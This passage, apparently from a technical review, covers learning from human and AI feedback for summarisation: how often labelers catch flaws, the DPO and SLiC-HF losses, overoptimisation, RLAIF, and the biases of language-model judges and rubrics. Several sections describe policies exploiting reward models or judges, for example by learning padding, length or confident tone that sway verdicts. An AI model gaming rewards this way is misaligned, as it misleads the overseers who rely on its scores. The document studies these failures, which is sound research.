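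The models make mistakes too, so a person checked a sample of the sentences that all five had flagged in summaries labelled faithful. Of 78 sentences, 61 were unsupported. Some contained leftover website text, a less worrying error than an invented fact. The share of summaries labelled faithful that had a sentence flagged by all five models ranged from 2% in one collection to 40% in another, so the problem depends heavily on the material and on how the labels were made. Where the problem is common, a reward model trained on these labels would learn to overlook one false sentence in a mostly accurate summary.

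Good prose might make a summary's content harder to judge. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, asked crowd workers to rate human summaries and those of five recent models on five-point scales. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 higher on coherence. The researchers argue that earlier studies, which asked only for an overall preference, let fluency hide missing content. Their results support this only in part. The same workers still preferred the human summaries overall, ranking them above any given model's between 66% and 90% of the time, although rating content separately may have made them more careful. The study does not cover the stronger models released since.

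*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether people can find flaws in a summary. Labelers wrote summaries about one aspect of a text, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Other labelers then listed every problem they could find. Even with no time limit, they found the planted flaw only 27% of the time.

Buying more labels and taking a majority vote would not fix this. If each labeler independently has a 27% chance of noticing a flaw, a majority of three notices it 18% of the time and a majority of five only 13%. Voting improved the Reddit labels because each labeler there was right more often than not. A team could instead act on any single objection, which would catch the flaw 79% of the time with five labelers. But this would also produce false alarms, since about a quarter of the labelers' unaided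 criticisms were invalid. Neither method can catch a flaw that nobody in the pool can see, however many labelers the team hires from it.

Better pay may not help much either. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked labels suggested by a model had a slight tendency to leave errors uncorrected, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Practice looks more promising. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited people online to check the facts in single sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Accuracy was 75.1% at first and 82.7% in a later round with people from the same pool, though some of the gain may have come from changes in who took part.

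### When a model points out the flaws

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model could help. They showed some labelers up to eight criticisms written by the same model that had produced many of the summaries. These labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. They listed about 50% more criticisms in roughly the same time, and the share that were valid barely changed (71%, against 73% without help). They also found fault with 78% of the summaries written by the model instead of 54%, and gave them an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

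The critiques made labelers' judgments more reliable and not much slower, but labelers still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The model also seemed to recognise some bad summaries without being able to explain what was wrong with them, and this gap was not clearly smaller in larger models. OpenAI later applied the idea to computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that models found substantially more deliberately inserted bugs than paid reviewers did, and that reviewers working with a model raised fewer false or trivial complaints than the model alone.

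More recent work looks at what people do when the model is wrong. Jain and colleagues varied how much of a fact-checking model's work people saw, and focused on 280 sentences on which the model was unsure. Without help, people were right 69.3% of the time. Seeing the search results and quotations the model had found raised this to 73.3%, without lowering accuracy on sentences the model had misjudged. When people also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they reached 86% where the model was right but did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

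*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. The model's help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but did not significantly raise it when the model was wrong.

Highlighting the suspect text may be enough to help people judge it. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata et al., 2026), 12 people answered questions using model-written answers and the documents behind them. Participants were right 78.1% of the time with no highlighting and 87.5% when colours marked sentences that were contradicted or unsupported by the documents. With explanations added, they were right 86.9% of the time, although they ranked that version as more useful. The highlighting came from a detector that was 97% accurate in this test. In a smaller trial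 with deliberately wrong highlighting, people did worse.

Showing labelers where to look in the source can also make summaries faster to check. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) reports that finding the relevant passage was the slowest step, so its labelers used software that highlighted likely ones.

It is less clear whether people benefit from seeing both sides of an argument. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one model wrote a defense of each summary sentence, another wrote a case against it, and a third reviewed the arguments and suggested a verdict to the labelers. Experts found the resulting labels 92.8% accurate, against 80.1% for an older dataset whose labelers had seen a single model's assessment. In the older dataset, 95% of the wrong labels matched that assessment. But the two datasets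 used different texts and labelers, and the newer labelers may have relied on the third model's verdict. When Jain and colleagues showed people two opposing arguments without such a verdict, the arguments neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored them.

The right kind of help also changes with experience. In Jain and colleagues' later round, the quotations no longer improved accuracy, and showing the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made the more practised checkers worse. None of these experiments trained a summariser on the assisted judgments. Most also asked people to find errors or rate single statements, whereas a reward model needs comparisons. Saunders and colleagues first tried a comparison-based version of their task but found it harder to work with.

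## Does removing the reward model remove the need for rankings?

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a policy on human comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, also avoids reinforcement learning, which makes it much simpler to run than PPO. It still needs rankings, because it learns from the same human comparisons as a reward model, and several experiments suggest that it learns less from them.

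### Solving for the reward

The derivation starts from the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies the supervised model's probability for each summary by exp(*r*/β) and divides by *Z*(*x*). Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term depends on how much more probable the optimal policy makes the summary. The second can't be computed in practice. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores. Both summaries in a comparison are of the same post, so β log *Z*(*x*) is the same for both and cancels:

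$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(B \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

The earlier example with two summaries confirms this. Their scores were 0 and 1, β was 0.5, and the optimal policy changed their probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to about 0.17 and 0.83. The logs of the ratios of new to old probability are −1.27 and 0.73, which differ by 2. Multiplying that difference by β gives the score gap of 1.

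DPO puts the policy in training in place of π\* and adjusts its weights to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. For a winning summary *y_w* and a losing one *y_l*, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss with β times the log ratio as the score. Suppose the policy is 7.4 times as likely as the supervised model to write the winner (a log ratio of +2) and 0.37 times as likely to write the loser (a log ratio of −1). With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, so the labeler's choice has a probability of 0.57 and the loss is 0.55.

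Training then makes the winner more probable and the loser less so. As with a reward model, the size of the change is proportional to the probability given to the wrong choice, here 0.43. This weighting was essential. When the team used a cruder loss that raised the winners' probability and lowered the losers' without the weighting, one of the resulting summaries consisted almost entirely of the word "when".

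β still controls how far the policy moves. A 73% prediction takes a margin of 1, which means a difference of 10 nats between the log ratios if β is 0.1, but only 2 nats if β is 0.5.

### The test on Reddit posts

For summaries, the team started with a supervised version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and used OpenAI's published comparisons of summaries written by other models. They trained one policy with DPO and one with PPO, and fine-tuned a third model on the winning summaries alone. They also ran best-of-N with up to 128 samples from the supervised model. GPT-4 compared each method's output with the reference summaries.

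The results depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it samples from the model's unchanged probabilities. Both DPO and PPO did best at temperature 0, where DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. At high temperatures PPO could fall to the level of GPT-J without fine-tuning, while DPO's win rate changed much less. DPO's highest win rate also exceeded that of best-of-N. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone brought no significant improvement. On CNN/Daily Mail articles, which neither policy had been trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

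To check GPT-4's judgments, Rafailov and colleagues asked 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, to compare some of the summaries. In a simple prompt, the team asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the important points. In a second prompt, they also asked for conciseness, because GPT-4 had favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Every comparison below is against PPO at temperature 0.

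| System (temperature) | Win rate, people | Win rate, GPT-4, concise prompt | Win rate, GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4 (concise) agrees with people | People agree with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (0.25) | 58% | 54% | 47% | 67% | 65% |
| Supervised model (0.25) | 43% | 32% | 27% | 79% | Not measured |
| PPO (1.0) | 17% | 12% | 13% | 85% | 87% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, which is a reasonable case for using it as a judge. But whether it rated DPO above PPO depended on the prompt. The human judgments are better evidence that DPO won, although with 272 of them the standard error is about three percentage points.

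It is less clear that DPO beat PPO at its best. OpenAI's 6.7B PPO policy had won about 70% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and the open reproduction reached nearly 80%. The judges were different each time, so these figures aren't directly comparable with 57%, but they suggest that the PPO run here could have done better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites later studies in which carefully tuned PPO matched or beat DPO on difficult tasks.

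### SLiC-HF and its hidden judge

Also in 2023, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, in *SLiC-HF*, trained Google's T5 models on the same comparisons with a ranking loss:

$$\text{loss} = \max\big(0,\ \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

The team set δ to 1, so the first term is zero once the winner is at least 2.7 times as probable as the loser. The second term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary imitation loss on a reference summary or another good one. It keeps the policy close to the supervised model without storing a frozen copy of that model in memory.

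The simpler version, SLiC-HF-direct, uses pairs taken directly from the human comparisons. In the other version, the supervised model generates eight summaries of each post, and a second model with 11 billion parameters, trained on the human comparisons, ranks them. This second model is either a reward model, which scores summaries one at a time, or a ranking model, which compares two at a time. The ranking model matched 73.2% of held-out human choices and the reward model 71.3%.

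The ranking model placed the direct version's summaries above the references 83% of the time, compared with 86% for the best version with a judge and 45% for the supervised model. Fine-tuning on the human-preferred summaries alone reached only 52%, so the losing summaries contain much of the useful information. But the direct version's summaries kept getting longer during training, and the team used the ranking model to choose a stopping point. Even then, the summaries averaged 41 words, compared with 27 for the references. The win rates are weak evidence anyway, because the ranking model learned from the same comparisons as the policies.

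The human results look stronger, but they concern the versions trained with a learned judge. A 770-million-parameter policy trained with the ranking model beat OpenAI's 6.7B PPO policy 66% of the time. With the reward model, it won 56% of the time, which was not a significant win. Its summaries were four or five words longer than OpenAI's, and at similar lengths the two systems did about equally well. Zhao and colleagues had shown that reinforcement learning was unnecessary here, but they had not shown that the policy could do as well without a learned judge.

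### What the methods save

The savings are in computing and engineering. The table uses Zhao and colleagues' figures for PPO and SLiC-HF. The figures for DPO follow from its loss function, which needs the policy and a frozen supervised model.

| Method | Separate model trained to judge | Summaries generated for training | Networks in memory while the policy trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 1 million | 4 |
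| SLiC-HF with a judge | Yes | 800,000 | 1 |
| SLiC-HF-direct | No | None | 1 |
| DPO | No | None | 2 |

For a 6.7B policy at four bytes per number, the weights and the optimiser's extra data take about 214 gigabytes with PPO, 107 with DPO and 80 with SLiC-HF. SLiC-HF with a judge also saves time, because the supervised model can write all the summaries in parallel before training begins, whereas PPO has to finish each update before generating the next batch.

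Removing the reward model does not reduce the human labour. As *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) points out, DPO relies on the same Bradley-Terry model as reward modelling and uses the same type of data, so a set of comparisons costs the same for either method. DPO also needs plenty of comparisons. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, using DPO with too few human comparisons left one model worse than before.

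### Scoring summaries that nobody has compared

DPO trains the policy only on summaries that people have already compared, so the new summaries the policy learns to write get no feedback. A separate reward model can score them.

A DPO policy contains a reward model of a kind, since β times the log ratio is a score for any summary. The DPO paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". One could use these implicit scores to judge new summaries, but they generalise differently from the scores of an explicit reward model.

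Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same data, with the same loss and from the same language models. In one test, the models learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement to answers that disagreed. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the team reworded the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

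The explicit model computes its score from the network's internal state after processing the text, and texts with similar meanings tend to produce similar states. The implicit score depends on the probability of the exact words. If training makes "sister" more probable after "My", it can make "sibling" less probable, because the probabilities of all possible next words must sum to one. The implicit score therefore partly brings back an old problem with training by imitation, which treats synonyms like mistakes.

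The difference was smaller in more realistic tests, and it didn't always favour the explicit models. After training on chat data, the explicit models were usually more accurate on similar chat answers and on paraphrased or translated ones, but the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were further from the training data. A summariser's new texts are mostly differently worded summaries of similar posts, where the explicit models had the advantage. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also found explicit models more accurate on newly generated answers.

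### Overoptimisation without a reward model

A policy's summaries can get worse as training continues even if it never trains against a reward model that it could exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit comparisons. They tried seven values of β with each of three losses: DPO, SLiC, and IPO, which aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. They used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with the references.

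Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the supervised model. With the loosest constraints, the 6.9B policies did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1B models showed signs of decline almost immediately, whereas the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted them about as well.

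The cause may differ from the one in reinforcement learning, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two summaries' log ratios. Log ratios of −10 and −13 give the same difference as +2 and −1. The policy can therefore make both summaries far less probable and still fit the labels, and the probability it removes has to go to other summaries.

The labels may leave much of the policy's behaviour undetermined. In an extreme case, labelers split evenly between summaries A and B, the supervised model is equally likely to write either, and nobody has judged summary C. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy gives A and B equal probability, so the policy could write each half the time, or each 1% of the time and C the other 98%. PPO's penalty would discourage the second policy if the supervised model rarely wrote C, because PPO applies the penalty to whatever the policy writes.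 DPO has no such check because it never samples C. In real runs, the preferred summaries also became less probable as training went on, while win rates improved at first and later worsened.

Training statistics were little help in finding the peak. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship, among policies of the same size, between the implicit scores' accuracy in predicting held-out choices and the quality of the summaries. Correcting the loss for length changed the curves but did not prevent the decline. A team using DPO therefore needs new judgments of its policy's summaries to know when to stop training, just as a team using PPO does.

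### Does an explicit reward model earn its cost?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on summaries. It compares two ways of training a Pythia policy, both using the DPO loss so that the optimiser could not explain any difference. The first is the usual method, which trains the policy on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The second trains a reward model on the same comparisons and uses it to score 25 summaries of each post written by the policy. The highest- and lowest-scoring summaries then serve as the preferred and rejected examples for DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across the dataset sizes tested, with no additional human labels.

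This is odd, because a reward model can't hold more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. The team also proved that the two routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, including perfect optimisation and a reward model and policy that can represent the same scores. They argue that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network trained on a limited number of comparisons learns judging better than writing.

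They tested this on tasks where judging should be no simpler than writing. For summaries of two words, the advantage shrank to about one point. It disappeared when they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L. A perfect judge of ROUGE-L would need to know each reference summary, and could therefore write it out.

Razin and colleagues reject a related explanation, that an implicit reward model is worse at judging because it also has to learn to write good answers. They trained implicit models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The models were right 99.3% of the time on new examples, slightly more often than explicit models, yet never produced a correct route. Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness to the sensitivity to exact wording. Both explanations are consistent with the gap on ordinary summaries, whose cause is disputed.

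Part of that gap may come from using old comparisons to train a new model. When GPT-4o labelled pairs of summaries from Swamy and colleagues' own supervised model, plain DPO on those pairs did about as well as DPO on newly scored summaries from the same model. Training the resulting DPO policy on scored summaries of its own improved it further. So a team without a reward model can recover some of the loss by labelling its own model's summaries, but it would have to buy new labels for each new model.

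*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that fresh text mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on chat requests and measured its length-corrected win rate on a standard benchmark. DPO on answers written before training reached 53%. When the team updated the answer-writing model every ten training steps, DPO reached 82%, compared with 75% for GRPO. Every run, including the first, used a reward model to rank the answers, so the results don't test whether one is necessary. They suggest that DPO's weakness is its fixed data rather than its loss. Replacing that data throughout training requires ranking answers much faster than people can.

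Results for methods without a reward model are mixed. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared DPO with optimising a reward directly, on dialogue. When training started from supervised models, DPO did better with Qwen, winning 82.0% of comparisons with the original chat model, while optimising a reward directly won 73.8%. With Gemma, DPO did far worse, at 54.2% against 75.9%. When training started from the original chat models, DPO was more than 20 points behind with both models. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) acknowledges the evidence for training on fresh samples but argues that methods for fixed data are still worth developing, especially ones that go beyond DPO. Asghari and colleagues (2026) found that methods without a reward model did worse in their setup.

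Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, proved that either DPO or learning a reward model first can perform better, depending on how well the reward model and the policy can represent the truth. They also constructed a case with a sparse reward, one that depends on only a few features of the text, in which learning a reward model first takes significantly fewer comparisons than DPO. If people's preferences about summaries also depend on only a few features, leaving out the reward model saves computation but increases the number of rankings a team has to buy.

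## Can a language model supply the rankings?

Language models can compare summaries much more cheaply than people can. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, trains the reward model on a language model's comparisons instead of human ones. People liked the resulting summaries of Reddit posts as much as those from a policy trained on human comparisons. The main worry is that a language model tends to repeat its mistakes, which the reward model can learn and the policy can then exploit.

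### Principles in place of labels

Anthropic introduced the method for a different task, training a chat assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels about harm (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022, *Constitutional AI*). The researchers first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. For each comparison, they showed a language model a conversation, two answers marked (A) and (B), and a principle for choosing between them, drawn at random from 16 they had written. One principle was to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. They used the probabilities the model gave to (A) and (B) as the label.

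Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels, but this may be partly because the instructions had changed. Earlier labelers had often rewarded evasive answers, whereas the team told the crowdworkers in the final test to prefer answers that explained a refusal.

The reward model's data still included 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, alongside 182,831 AI comparisons about harm. But the principles made the training easier to inspect, because they were only 16 sentences long, while the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels is too much for anyone to take in. Overoptimisation was still a problem, and after too much training the assistant answered most provocative prompts with stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

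### How a model compares two summaries

Lee and colleagues tested whether AI labels could replace human ones entirely. They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, label the same pairs of Reddit summaries that OpenAI's labelers had judged. For each pair, the procedure was as follows:

1. The prompt gave instructions like those for human raters, then the post and the two summaries. It asked the model to discuss their coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.
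2. The software added the model's explanation to the prompt and asked for the preferred summary.
3. Instead of letting the model answer, the software read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to 1.
4. It repeated these steps with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the two results.

Suppose summary A comes first and the model gives "1" a probability of 0.68 and "2" a probability of 0.12, with the rest on other tokens. Rescaling gives A 0.68/0.80, or 0.85. If A gets only 0.45 when it comes second, the average is 0.65. This is a soft label, and the reward model learns from it by minimising

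$$\text{loss} = -0.65 \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - 0.35 \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

The loss is lowest when the score gap is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. A hard label that named A the winner would keep pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard ones. But when their labeling model reasoned before choosing, its explanation usually named a winner and the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so they had to limit them to between 40% and 60%.

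Averaging the model's preferences over both orders of the summaries matters because models often favour whichever summary is in a particular position. When the order was swapped, PaLM 2 Large still chose the same position for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so for 56%, nearly always the second. If a model gives the second summary a 90% chance of being better in either order, each summary averages 0.5, so the reward model doesn't learn a false preference from that pair.

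PaLM 2 Large matched the human choice 78.0% of the time, the next smaller model 73.8% and Extra-Small 62.7%. The team compared the top figure with the 73% to 77% agreement between people in OpenAI's project. That comparison favours the model, because the test included only pairs on which the human labeler had been highly confident. Asking the model for an explanation first raised agreement by about one percentage point. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not improve agreement on summaries, and with eight examples it fell to 69.8%.

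### What people thought of the results

The team trained one reward model on the AI labels and another on the human labels, then trained a PaLM 2 Extra-Small policy against each. Three people ranked the summaries of each post.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | After correcting for length |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the supervised model | 71% | 59% |
| Human labels against the supervised model | 73% | 61% |
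| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |
| AI labels from Extra-Small against the supervised model | 68% | 59% |
| Direct AI scoring against the supervised model | 74% | 65% |
| Direct AI scoring against AI labels from Extra-Small | 60% | 56% |

The main result is the tie in the third row. It held even though the reward model trained on AI labels matched held-out human choices less often than the one trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3%). Both policies wrote summaries about a quarter longer than the supervised model's, and length accounts for more than half of each policy's advantage over that model, measured in log-odds. Length can't explain the tie, because the two policies' summaries were almost equally long. Training a reward model on both AI and human labels brought no improvement over human labels alone.

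The fourth row is more surprising, because a labeling model no larger than the policy, which matched people's choices less than two thirds of the time, still produced a policy that people preferred to the supervised model. The 68% was not significantly lower than the 71% from the large model's labels. A model can learn a useful pattern from many weak labels if their errors aren't all in the same direction, and averaging the two orders had removed much of the largest shared error.

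The policies seemed to have somewhat different faults. The one trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age of 20 that the post did not mention. The one trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences and ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?", a question the writer had not asked. In a blind check of 70 examples, people found no significant difference between the two in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

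### Scoring without a reward model

The last two rows of the table come from a simpler method, in which the language model scores each new summary during training. The prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10. The software reads the probability of each possible score and takes the average:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 7.1. The software then rescales the score to between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward.

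Direct scoring needs neither comparisons nor a reward model, so no labels go stale as the policy changes. People preferred summaries from the policy trained this way to those from the policy trained on comparisons made by the same Extra-Small model. The team suspects that some of the language model's judgment is lost when a reward model is trained to reproduce it. They did not compare direct scoring with human labels head to head, so the 74% isn't evidence that direct scoring works better than human labels.

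The language model also has to read every post and summary in the training run. Eight passes through the Reddit posts require over 900,000 readings, compared with about 184,000 when the model only labels comparisons (two for each of 92,000 pairs). Lee and colleagues used the small model here to save computation.

### Whose preferences are they?

RLAIF mostly moves human work to an earlier stage rather than removing it. The PaLM 2 models had already learned to follow instructions, though not through reinforcement learning. When Bai and colleagues had a model reason before choosing, they used one trained on human comparisons of helpfulness. Lee and colleagues chose their prompt by checking the labels it produced against several thousand human comparisons. A team in a field without such comparisons would have to collect some or use an untested prompt.

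Human errors and a language model's errors also differ in kind. Suppose people get 27% of comparisons wrong at random. With enough labels, the reward model still learns which sort of summary is better, because the random errors favour each side about equally. Suppose instead that a language model judges every pair correctly except the 5% in which one summary contains padding, where it always chooses the padded summary. It is right 95% of the time, but its labels favour padding whenever padding appears, so the reward model learns to score padding highly and reinforcement learning then makes it common.

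Human labelers share habits too, as the copied summaries of 2019 showed, but a team can replace a careless labeler or hire people with different habits. A single labeling model brings the same habits to every pair, and sampling labels from it repeatedly may not help. When Lee and colleagues sampled several explanations for each pair and averaged the labels, agreement with people fell.

Making a language-model judge more consistent can make it less accurate. *RAR²* (2026), a study of training on written criteria, reports that always taking the judge's most probable output made its verdicts more stable but cut agreement with experts by more than 15%.

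### What can sway a judge

Position bias persists in models that compare answers. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) lists it among their faults, along with a bias towards length. Reversing the order of the summaries corrects for position bias but not for length bias, because the longer summary is longer in both orders.

Models also tend to favour their own writing. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues had five recent models rate one another's summaries alongside human ones, leaving out each model's ratings of its own work. Putting those ratings back reversed the order of the human and model summaries for some models and qualities. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of judging by written criteria, points out that this bias comes from the model and not the prompt,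 so rewording the prompt doesn't remove it. The bias matters for RLAIF because the labeling model and the policy are often related, as they were in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Human raters confirmed the improvement in that experiment, so any favouritism did limited damage.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether reading a judge's explanation can expose a biased verdict. They took pairs of summaries that a single model had written to carry the same content in different words, and added labels suggesting that a language model had written one and an older program the other. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters served as judges.

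When the judges were asked simply for a verdict and a reason, the reason was poor evidence of what produced the verdict. They almost never called a tie, although the summaries were equivalent. When the team first swapped the labels and then revealed the right ones, the judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. Even when the labels did not change a verdict, the explanation changed a good deal. Either padding one summary with repetition or rewriting it in a more confident tone shifted 4% to 11% of verdicts towards it, and the explanations often praised that summary for detail or precision.

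Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made them more susceptible to padding and tone, with shifts of 8% to 14%. The shifts fell to 2% or less when the judges first wrote notes on each quality, with supporting quotations, and then scored from those notes alone, without adding to them. With this stricter procedure, they called a tie for 82% to 94% of the equivalent pairs. The team gives no confidence intervals, and larger judges may be harder to sway. Still, RLAIF would be a severe test of any judge, since the policy is rewarded whenever it finds a cue that sways the judge.

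### Criteria instead of comparisons

Newer methods often drop comparisons and have a model check each answer against a rubric, a list of written criteria with weights. If the judge's verdict *z_k* is 1 when criterion *k* is met and 0 otherwise, and *w_k* is its weight, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Faults get negative weights, which count in the numerator but not the denominator. The example uses the post about a first date at the beach, with invented weights and three invented summaries.

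| Criterion | Weight | "First date ever, at the beach. Any advice?" | "Date at the beach. Any advice?" | "Beach date after 3 years in a relationship. Any advice?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the writer has never been on a date | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Asks for advice | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the beach | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Implies that the couple are already together | −3 | No | No | Yes |
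| **Reward** | | 6/6 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 0/6 = 0 |

Each of these rewards comes with reasons, unlike a score from a reward model. But a summary that met the first three criteria in the table and invented an age for the writer would still earn 1, unless the rubric also had a criterion about unsupported statements. Two summaries that met every criterion would tie even if one was much better written. Chen and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of rubrics, which separate bad answers from acceptable ones better than good answers from excellent ones.

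Comparisons can pick up qualities that nobody has listed. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising attorneys judged model-written answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three intended levels of quality. Their comparisons matched the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 for their rubric scores. The review of legal grading adds that GPT-5.4 also matched the attorneys' ordering more closely when it made comparisons. The gap between comparisons and rubric scores may be smaller for short summaries than for answers to specialist legal questions.

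What a policy learns from a rubric depends on which criteria are easiest to meet. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training on 402 prompts with about seven criteria each. The average score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 and the answers became a third shorter, but the largest gains were on style, phrasing and format. Some criteria about content and facts remained unmet, and these would probably matter most for a summariser.

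### Does better judging train a better model?

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this on medical and scientific questions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026). They trained policies with under 2 billion parameters on rubric scores from judges with 3 and 20 billion parameters, and varied how the judges answered. They measured the judges' accuracy by comparing their verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models.

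In one experiment, the judge scored each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false. This made the 20-billion-parameter judge less accurate in all four settings, but the trained policies did better on seven of eight tests, mostly by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is probably because finer scores produce fewer ties, which matters because the team trained with GRPO. If six of eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied and don't show which answer is better.

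Policies usually did best when the judge gave its verdict before its critique, especially with the smaller judge. The team suggests that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it. This result seems to conflict with Tapwal and colleagues' advice to put the evidence first, but their procedure required quotations and did not allow additions, while an ordinary critique has neither restriction.

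*RAR²* shows a case where better judging did help. The team had a judge check each answer several times against each criterion and asked how much of the variation came from real differences between answers. If φ is the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same answer, the reliability of the average of *K* verdicts is

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\varphi}{1 + (K - 1)\varphi}$$

When φ is 0.2, one verdict has a reliability of 0.2 and the average of five has a reliability of 0.56. The method keeps a criterion in the reward for a prompt only if it is sufficiently likely that at least half the variation is real. On medical conversations, over 40% of the criteria gave unstable verdicts. Filtering the criteria this way raised the average score across five tests from 30.6 to 33.7 for a 4-billion-parameter policy, and from 43.9 to 47.5 for a 30-billion-parameter one.

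Both studies suggest that a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its value for training. A useful judge must reliably distinguish between the answers the current policy writes, which may all be of similar quality. This fits Lee and colleagues' comparison of a brief and a detailed prompt, in which the reward model that agreed less with people trained the better policy.

### Who writes the criteria, and who checks them

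Experts write the best rubrics, but they work slowly. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, about ten for each of the test's 5,000 medical conversations. At that rate, experts would have to write over a million criteria to give each of the roughly 117,000 Reddit posts in OpenAI's training set its own rubric, which would bring back the labour that AI feedback was meant to save.

Language models can write rubrics cheaply, but they tend to focus on format and length and miss unstated requirements. Chen and colleagues cite a test on 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised judges' accuracy by 27% on average. In another study they cite, unchecked model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 42.9%, from 55.6% with no rubric.

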